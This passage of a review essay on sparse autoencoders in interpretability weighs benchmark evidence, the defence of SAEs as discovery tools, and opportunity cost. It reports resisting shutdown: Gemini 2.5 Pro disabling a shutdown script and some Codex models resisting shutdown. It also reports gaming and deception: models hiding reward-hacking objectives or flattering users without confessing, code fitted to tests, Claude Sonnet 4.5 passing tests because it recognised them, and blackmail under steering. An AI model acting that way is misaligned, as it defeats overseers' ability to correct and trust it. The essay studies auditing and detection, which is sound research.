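|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing score measures whether someone can use the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. The baselines scored up to 0.87 on automated interpretability tests, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

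Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs. This is roughly true if one picks the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline did well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons covering different layers and models, the trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

The directions in the close-to-random baseline can also align partly with true features. A direction can combine 0.8 of its random starting point with 0.6 of a true feature at right angles to it. It then meets the required similarity to its starting point and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. When the team raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers the similarity with the feature to about 0.31, probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

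Training therefore improved the SAEs, but much of their performance on these tests didn't depend on it. An SAE with random directions kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the probing test. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some are likely to track a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

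### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

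The SAEs may have been accurately describing structure in the text. A random network still usually represents a word with the same numbers each time it appears, so it can preserve some of the sparse structure of language. An SAE might find a latent for a rare word such as "serendipitous", and that latent would be easy to describe even though the network had learned nothing. When the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

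The other interpretation is that the scores are flawed. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the current title emphasizes the scores. Heap and colleagues did find that the SAEs had learned different things from trained and random networks, a difference the scores missed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if the model was forming more abstract concepts. In random networks, they still responded to only one or a few tokens.

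Both interpretations can be true, and under either one a high score doesn't show that a latent represents something the model learned. This weakens some of the early evidence for SAEs, which relied on similar scores. However, Bricken and colleagues had compared their one-layer model with one with random weights and found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models than in large ones.

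### When recovery should succeed

Mathematicians have long known conditions under which sparse features are recoverable in principle. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses one such condition to explain why SAEs might work. Suppose at most k features are active at once and, in any set of 2k feature directions, none is a linear combination of the others. Then there is only one way to write each activation as a combination of k or fewer features. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that equals zero, which the condition rules out.

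An SAE may still fail to find this explanation because its encoder is very simple. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution for SAEs and shows that it generally doesn't fully recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse.

The small SAE with three latents has the correct directions but still gets the features' strengths wrong. When the first and third features were present with strengths of 3 and 2, its latents gave 1.8 and 0.2. If the third feature had a strength of 1.5, the SAE would miss it completely. Cui and colleagues call these errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing. They become less common as features become sparser, because two features are then less likely to be present together.

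Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the analysis assumes an idealised SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, which limits how far it applies to real language models. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight during training to errors in entries that mix several features, and they report that this made latents more interpretable.

Even if the best solution is correct, training may not reach it. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the correct features give nearly the lowest possible loss when their directions overlap little. It also shows that training can get stuck in worse solutions, in which one latent responds to several features while others never activate. Better training methods might avoid these solutions, but they wouldn't make the "animal" latent activate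 on dogs, because in that case the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two SAEs that reconstruct the same data accurately must have nearly the same dictionary. Since real SAEs often have different dictionaries, at least one of those assumptions must fail in practice.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because its dictionary contains a series of smaller ones. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The training loss sums the errors from all these reconstructions.

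In the dog example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If that latent is inactive on "dog", the reconstruction of (1, 1) is (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0), with an error of 1. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.59λ, or 0.059 if λ is 0.1, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, using a Matryoshka SAE instead of a standard BatchTopK SAE reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. On most tests, Matryoshka SAEs also improved or stayed about the same as their size increased, while other designs often got worse.

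Bussmann and colleagues concluded that such defects come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits. Their results support this for absorption, but other defects remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee that different runs will find the same features. Matryoshka SAEs also did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

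To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, removed duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, this SAE had more reproducible latents than a standard one and explained nearly as much of the variance.

### What the failures count against

These failures are not good evidence against superposition. Absorption can happen even when all the features are at right angles, and Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data. To refute superposition, someone would have to show that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions, which none of these experiments tested. But the results do remove some of the support for superposition, because researchers had seen interpretable latents as confirmation of the theory, and the work on random SAEs and random networks shows that such latents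 can appear for other reasons.

The stronger story has less support. The circles had already led Olah to allow features with several dimensions, and latents that break down into other latents count against the idea that a dictionary is a list of basic units. The results from embedding models weaken this criticism, because many common features persisted as the dictionaries grew. If the error that SAEs leave behind contained structure that no set of sparse directions could describe, it would support Lewis Smith's doubts about a complete catalogue, but nobody has established that it contains such structure.

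Absorption and the problems with massive activations are mainly evidence against current training methods, because changing those methods greatly reduced both problems. So are the failures on equally common artificial features, since TopK recovered nearly all of those features.

The remaining instability between runs is harder to classify. If training gets stuck in poor solutions, better methods could make the dictionaries agree. But some regions of activation space may have many equally good sets of directions, and then even a perfectly trained SAE would learn an arbitrary one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents cover the same regions in each run, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the stronger story is wrong about those regions, because they have no single correct dictionary to recover.

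## The defence that sparse autoencoders are for discovery

A partly arbitrary dictionary could still point someone to a concept they had not thought of, even though it can't serve as a complete list of what a model represents. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a way to find such concepts.

### Known and unknown concepts

Their argument has four steps:

1. SAEs have lost at tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model more sycophantic.
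2. They have succeeded at tasks in which the concept is the answer, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.
3. There is a reason for this difference. Many good methods exist for acting on a known concept, but few can list unknown concepts that meet some criterion.
4. The negative results are therefore no reason to avoid SAEs for discovery.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, someone studying headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

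They also argue that a latent's errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose a latent is active on only 60 of 100 headlines about protests. It would miss 40% of them as a detector, but it may still be good enough as a clue. If those 60 headlines get more clicks than average, a researcher can read them and guess that protests attract readers. The researcher can then test the guess without the latent, by having a language model label every headline as being about a protest or not.

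This defence is limited because a concept found with an SAE becomes a known concept once researchers name it, and a probe trained on the new labels will probably track it better than the latent does. The SAE may therefore contribute only one idea to a project. The value of that idea depends on how hard it would have been to think of without the SAE, so claims about discovery need baselines as much as claims about probing do.

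The division between known and unknown concepts also rests on few cases. When Peng and colleagues presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they described only two positive results in detail, and they had made the distinction after seeing which results were positive. The software company's regular expressions are an exception, since the concept was known and the SAE did well. Peng and colleagues allow for such exceptions, but a discovery task on which SAEs failed to beat simpler methods would do more damage to their argument.

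### Hypotheses from labelled text

The best evidence for the defence comes from a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for finding which concepts in a set of texts predict an outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. An SAE turns each document's embedding into a short list of active latents. A statistical model picks the latents that best predict the outcome. For each chosen latent, a language model then compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

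Running the method on headlines and click data might produce the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks. The other main test was to find concepts in US Congress speeches that predict the speaker's party.

A large dictionary will contain some latents that match the outcome by chance. If 4,000 latents have nothing to do with clicks, testing each at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 200. A researcher who picks 20 of these and tests them on new headlines should expect about one to pass again. Testing on separate data is therefore essential, and it is easy with this method because each hypothesis is a sentence that anyone can check.

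Movva and colleagues did run baselines. They tried selecting entries of the original embeddings instead of latents, asking a language model for hypotheses, fitting topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) and counting short phrases. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper, so this is not an independent assessment, but the comparison is broader than in most work on SAEs.

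Others have used the same approach to compare language models. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the project that Smith and Nanda supervised, Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for habits that distinguish one model's replies from another's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used tables more often than a Qwen model, by 38.1 points, which a regular user might have noticed. It also produced more corrupted characters, by 35.4 points, which few people would have thought to test for.

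Social scientists have also taken up the method. "Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data" (2025) combines SAE-based concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. "Conditional Hypothesis Generation" changes the selection step to account for other variables, so a researcher could ask, for example, what predicts clicks among headlines on the same topic.

These successes are about texts, though, and the language model only supplies the embeddings. A latent can help explain why people click on headlines whether or not it matches anything the model uses. Most criticisms of SAEs therefore don't undermine these results, but the results also have less to do with the original purpose of understanding models.

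### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on bad health, legal or car maintenance advice had the same effect, and used an SAE to look for the cause.

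Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary text. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They then steered with each one and narrowed the list to ten that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

The most powerful of the ten was active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. This suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened the nasty ones.

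Up to this point the concept was unknown. Wang and colleagues then used the latent as a detector, which is a task for a known concept. The latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. It also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

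A simpler method might have done this second job as well. Soligo and colleagues found a direction with similar effects in another model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. This method requires examples of both kinds of answer, which Wang and colleagues also had. Wang and colleagues reported making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of working with directions, but their main results include no measured comparison.

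The texts that activated the latent suggested the idea of a persona, whereas a difference between averages doesn't come with a description. But when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A researcher reading this could have come up with the same explanation without an SAE, but would still have needed a way to test it inside GPT-4o.

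Wang and colleagues also tried a harder search, ranking latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data without using the 44 questions that elicited the bad behaviour. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone who didn't know that the model was misaligned might have found a warning by reading 100 descriptions. That person would not have known which latents mattered, because Wang and colleagues had used the known behaviour to find the ones that caused it. They described the study as a fairly easy audit, since the problem was already known, easy to reproduce and caused by a short period of training.

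### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses a dictionary more directly to explain how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with transcoders, tracing how active latents influenced one another and the output. Peng and colleagues count transcoders as SAEs in their argument.

In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme in advance. In another experiment, the model added 36 and 59. One latent represented a final digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to the answer, 95.

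Lindsey and colleagues checked the planning result by intervening on the model. This is good evidence that the latents were involved, but it doesn't compare the method with another way of making the discovery. A probe could test whether a model represents "rabbit" at the end of the first line, but someone would have to suspect this before training the probe. Circuit tracing therefore fits Peng and colleagues' account of discovery well. It is also one of the clearer benefits of SAE research, because it developed from the same dictionaries and produced explanations that people could test.

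In the debate that Marks copied to the Google DeepMind post, Arthur Conmy called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would provide direct safety value that other methods could not. A method that explains a harmless behaviour, such as planning a rhyme, may not explain why a model deceives someone.

### Auditing games

A more practical test is to hide a problem in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers reward models, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, and some of those used SAEs to identify it and trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

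This appears to be a success for discovery, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well, as Marks pointed out in the debate over Google DeepMind's results. The game also can't show how much SAEs helped, because only four teams played and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made the game repeatable. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

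The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best addition, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. In the SAE test, the agent received descriptions of the SAE latents that were active on 50 general prompts, after a filter removed sets of descriptions with no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs provided little benefit for any type of target model.

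SAEs did help with one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active latents included some for AI governance and criticism of governments. But the best text-based tools succeeded in 15 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14.

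AuditBench counts against the defence because the hidden behaviours were unknown concepts, and SAEs did worse than methods that used only text. This was partly the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted the tests, and the SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour, though a better investigator might have followed up the clue.

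The text-based tools also had an advantage on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour, and a model trained this way may reproduce the documents' contents when it continues plain text. The hardest group of models was trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and then more strongly against confessing. On that group, no tool, including SAEs, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

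### Behaviour that nobody planted

A behaviour that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find, because it can leave traces unrelated to the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the code named two quantities "max" and "min" although they did not set the maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

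The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and turned some into prediction tasks. A second model read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the change would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. In some runs it could also read the target's active SAE latents at up to 32 tokens per request. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, this changed its AUROC by −0.005 compared with reading the conversation alone. Other settings gave changes between −0.001 and +0.004, none distinguishable from zero. The newer tools that describe activations in words didn't help either.

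The tools usually revealed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. If a latent for names is active and the model makes a mistake, someone still has to work out whether the names caused the mistake.

A defender could object that this did not test discovery, because each prediction already named the possible cause. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a newer Anthropic tool had suggested an explanation. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. The table shows how often the tool's explanation was among the first three hypotheses, and how often it was the first.

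| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first three (first) | Opus 4.5: first three (first) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | 10/10 (9/10) | 6/10 (3/10) |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10/10 (10/10) | 10/10 (10/10) |
| Writing a rhyming couplet | 8/10 (2/10) | 10/10 (7/10) |
| Repeating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | 10/10 (10/10) | 10/10 (6/10) |

The couplet is a version of the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, and the cause was again planning ahead. The discovery seems less impressive if a language model can guess this from a description of the behaviour, though the guesses may partly reflect the result Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues chose models trained before the newer tool's results came out, but the earlier work may still have been in their training data, so the other three cases are better evidence.

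Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually name roughly the right cause of a strange behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is finding out which guess is right. In their study, an AI agent investigated each behaviour by running 10 to 15 experiments, which cost about $0.96, not counting the cost of running the target model. At that rate, testing 100 guesses would cost less than $10.

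Guessing why a model did something works only if changing the prompt can show whether the guess is right. Changing the prompt wouldn't easily show whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Someone also has to notice a strange behaviour before they can guess at its cause, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools may be more useful for scanning many conversations to find one. The corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B are a discovery of that kind.

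### SAEs in audits of new models

Anthropic has used SAEs while training and checking its own models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how the company tested the model, included a section on monitoring activations across large numbers of training transcripts and an analysis of features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a web digest of the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output. The latents' labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

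*Section 4b* of the digest also describes an automated pipeline that looked for latents related to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Anthropic chose these concepts before looking, so they were known concepts, and by Peng and colleagues' argument probes should be better at finding them. The digest doesn't compare the pipeline with probes, so it shows that Anthropic found SAEs worth using, but not that they were the best tool.

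Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, also reports interpretability findings. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic mostly hedges such findings, since nobody can directly check what a model believed but did not write. An auditor looking for evaluation awareness already has a hypothesis, so the tool supports or weakens that hypothesis rather than generating it.

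A newer method now competes with SAEs as a tool for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the method aims to reconstruct activations through something readable, but it uses ordinary text instead of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that it has learned a great deal from SAEs and similar tools, but that they "don't speak for themselves".

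Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in other languages. An AI agent using the method also did better than the baselines on the model with the hidden objective from the earlier auditing game, and could succeed without access to the training data.

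Researchers using the same method also found that Opus 4.6 planned the couplet's rhyme. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steered the model accordingly, the rhyme changed about half the time. The planning result therefore doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary, although researchers first found it with one.

The descriptions are easier to read than lists of latents, but they can include made-up details, such as a king the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying failure in a small Qwen model. The method begins by training on another model's guesses about what an activation means. When the researchers used entirely implausible guesses for this step, 99.3% of the method's later statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee a good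 explanation, as was also the case with partly random SAEs.

Newer methods have not clearly displaced SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a complement to existing tools, and Anthropic used both it and SAEs on Mythos Preview. An SAE processes an activation with a simple calculation, whereas their method has to run a large language model to write each description. SAEs will therefore probably remain attractive for scanning huge numbers of transcripts, while written descriptions suit the close study of a few. Neither has proved reliable on natural behaviour, since Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from either.

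### A kind of clustering

Some researchers had already lowered their expectations in 2025. In the same discussion as Marks, another commenter described SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, closer to clustering than to a method for finding a model's "true representational directions".

Clustering algorithms sort similar items into groups. A shop that used one to sort its customers would not expect the groups to be the only correct ones, because they would change if it asked for ten groups instead of five or ran the algorithm from a different starting point. An SAE is more flexible, since an activation can belong to several groups at once and to each more or less strongly, but it involves similar choices. If an SAE is a clustering tool, disagreement between two dictionaries is inconvenient but does not refute the method.

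On this view, the natural baselines for SAEs are other ways of grouping data. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made this comparison on an image model. The researchers withheld object labels during training, then checked whether the latents matched the labelled objects. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and principal components scored well on some measures. A form of matrix factorisation was a strong competitor and also found concepts such as "person" and "toilet". The paper concludes that the SAE's concepts were more visually consistent than those of k-means and principal components. This favours SAEs, but by a smaller margin than one would expect if they had uncovered the concepts the model actually uses.

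The same commenter liked Anthropic's circuit tracing partly because it allowed some manual adjustment and did not depend on a true set of directions. But the commenter was unsure whether SAEs generated better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training beforehand. On that question, AuditBench's later results for planted behaviours were discouraging. The commenter also thought that methods without access to internals might stop being enough, which would be a reason to keep developing tools that use them.

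Marks, who held a similar view of SAEs, doubted that complete and exact interpretability would be worth much more than a vague kind. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. By that standard, SAEs cannot be defended on the grounds that they will become valuable only once they are nearly perfect. The hypotheses from labelled text and the persona study count in their favour, and the two benchmarks count against them.

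### Whether discovery would have been enough

Discovery was part of the case for SAEs from the start. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features so that people could look for dangers nobody had thought to test for. Peng and colleagues are therefore defending an original purpose of SAEs, finding the unexpected, rather than inventing a new one to rescue a failed tool. They do give up the hope of finding everything.

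Using SAEs only for discovery justifies a smaller investment. To find out why people click on headlines, a researcher needs an SAE trained on text embeddings and a language model to describe its latents. Work on SAE design helped here, since Peng and colleagues describe TopK SAEs as a common choice and mention later changes that reduce dead latents and absorption. But the researcher doesn't need a dictionary with tens of millions of latents for a commercial model, or years of small improvements in reconstruction. The persona study is the best argument for larger dictionaries, because it used 2.1 million latents to investigate a real safety problem in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues said the study had made them more positive about SAEs, and they encouraged others to invest in similar methods.

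The value of discovery also depends on which problems matter most. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their whole argument and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a company that wants to stop its model from helping to build weapons already knows what to look for. Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from finding problems that nobody had anticipated. Nanda saw good arguments on both sides but leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus. Even on Nanda's view, the discovery tools would not have to be SAEs.

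The discovery defence is fairly strong for datasets, because SAEs have beaten several reasonable alternatives there. For models, it rests on a handful of case studies, most without a measured comparison, and on two benchmarks in which SAEs added little. This evidence justifies continued research, but it probably doesn't justify having made SAEs the field's main project. Someone investing for discovery alone in 2024 would have wanted to know early whether SAEs beat searching the training data or asking a language model for guesses. Researchers reported those comparisons in 2025 and 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their large SAEs for Claude and GPT-4.

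## Opportunity cost and long-term value

Whether the field over-invested in SAEs also depends on what the same people would otherwise have done and how many were already working on each option.

### Total and marginal value

The total value of a line of research is everything it produces, and its marginal value is what one more researcher would add. The two can differ greatly, because the first people to join usually take the most promising projects and later ones increasingly repeat or refine that work. A field is using its researchers well when none of them could add more by switching to another line of research.

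Suppose a field has 100 researchers, who can each do either steady work or a long shot. A researcher on steady work produces 1 unit of value a year. The long shot has a 10% chance of being workable at all. If it is, each researcher on it has an independent 5% chance per year of making a breakthrough worth 500 units, and a second breakthrough adds nothing. With n people on the long shot, its expected value for the year is:

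```
0.10 × 500 × (1 − 0.95^n)  =  50 × (1 − 0.95^n)
```

The first researcher adds 2.5 units, well over what steady work would produce. Each later one adds 5% less than the one before, because someone else may make the breakthrough anyway. The eighteenth adds 1.05 units, but the nineteenth would add 0.99, which is less than steady work would produce, so the field should stop at 18 researchers.

| Researchers on the long shot | Expected value of the long shot | Value added by the last to join | Expected value of the whole field |
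|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 100 |
| 18 | 30.1 | 1.05 | 112.1 |
| 40 | 43.6 | 0.34 | 103.6 |
| 80 | 49.2 | 0.04 | 69.2 |

With 40 people, the long shot produces slightly more per person than steady work, so the field is better off than if it had ignored the idea. But the field would gain about 8.6 units by moving 22 of them to steady work. Showing that work on SAEs produced more per person on average than the alternative therefore doesn't rule out over-investment. Failure wouldn't prove over-investment either, since the long shot fails 94% of the time even with the right number of people.

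The right number of researchers depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. It would rise to 40 if either the chance that the idea is workable were 30% instead of 10%, or the breakthrough were worth 1,500 units instead of 500. People who agree on everything that has happened so far could therefore still disagree about whether the field over-invested.

Finding out that an idea doesn't work is also valuable, because it frees people to work on other things. Suppose five researchers could spend a year establishing whether the long shot is workable. If it isn't, everyone does steady work the next year and produces 100 units. If it is, the field should put 63 people on it, for an expected output of about 517 units. With a 10% chance that it is workable, the expected output for that year is about 142 units, compared with 112 without the test. Running the test therefore means losing 5 units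 of steady work to gain about 30. Much of the reason to try an uncertain method is to learn quickly whether it works.

### Google DeepMind's view of its own work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it learned too slowly. In its December 2025 retrospective, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, but did not feel that it had learned much either way in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nanda said much the same about the first half of 2024 in a talk the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

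In that time, researchers had shown that SAEs could be applied to the largest models without failing, and the DeepMind team had found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given level of sparsity. Still, nobody could say what a better score meant. An SAE with no error would have been wonderful, but the team considered that highly unrealistic. It didn't know how small the error had to be, or what a person could do with an SAE that had slightly less of it. In the example, a better score barely changed the estimate of whether the long shot was workable.

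The team now thinks it should have used proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. One example is auditing games, which are practice for finding hidden objectives in more powerful systems. In the retrospective, the team suggests checking a proxy task by asking whether success on it would really make you think you were closer to the goal. They decided that lower reconstruction error did not pass this check because they could not name a clear goal it stood in for.

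The team learned more from proxy tasks, which gave disappointing results on harmful intent and unlearning but also helped show where SAEs were useful. In one project that the team supervised, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using SAEs to study hallucination when they found latents that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. The effect was more convincing because the researchers had not searched for latents that affected refusals. The team valued the project mainly as evidence that SAEs were good for exploration, and less for what it revealed about hallucination.

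In the retrospective, the team also admits to a bias towards "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying, which it says is strong among interpretability researchers. The team contrasts this with its own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Methods that look inside a model take substantial resources to apply to one of that size, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team investigated no further. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

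The DeepMind team was assessing its own work in hindsight while recommending a new strategy, which gave it some reason to judge the old one harshly. Still, few people are better placed to say how much the team learned in those months. Its account is weaker evidence about other groups. OpenAI, for example, had already tried to measure how useful latents were on 61 classification tasks by June 2024.

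According to the retrospective, the team cut back SAE research in March 2025 because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment". That is a judgement about marginal value. But the team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out completely how a network functions, was overcrowded.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The retrospective's main example of a simple method succeeding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

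Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model less aware that it was in a test. As Nanda describes the method, they recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on another like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the second from the first. They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it took the misalignment tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

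SAEs did not beat this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts. This surprised the DeepMind team, which wrote that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to help with steering against something as abstract as awareness of being tested. Nanda said the long effort to reverse-engineer networks had been essentially useless for this problem.

The example is evidence against the hope that SAEs would find cleaner directions than simpler methods, and it has the advantage of involving a real problem in a commercial model. It is less useful for judging what researchers should have known in 2024. According to the retrospective, nobody before 2025 had observed models behaving differently because they recognised a test, apart from minor cases, so nobody could have compared methods on this task when the largest SAE projects began.

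The 8% figure also needs care because the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing. Subtracting it could then have caused some of the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check.

Lindsey's team also started from curiosity rather than a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often in the tests. Many of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail people more often. A team that had looked only for the direction that best suppressed such remarks might have missed the one that increased blackmail.

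### What else people could have worked on

Opportunity cost depends on what was possible at the time. Only some of the methods that now look like good alternatives to SAEs were available when the surge began.

| Alternative | Available in early 2024? | Was it neglected? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Yes | Widely known, but researchers had seldom tested them against SAEs on safety problems |
| Steering with differences between activations | Yes | In use, but often missing from SAE papers as a baseline |
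| Building better datasets and searching training data | Yes | Hard to tell, since much of this work happens outside interpretability |
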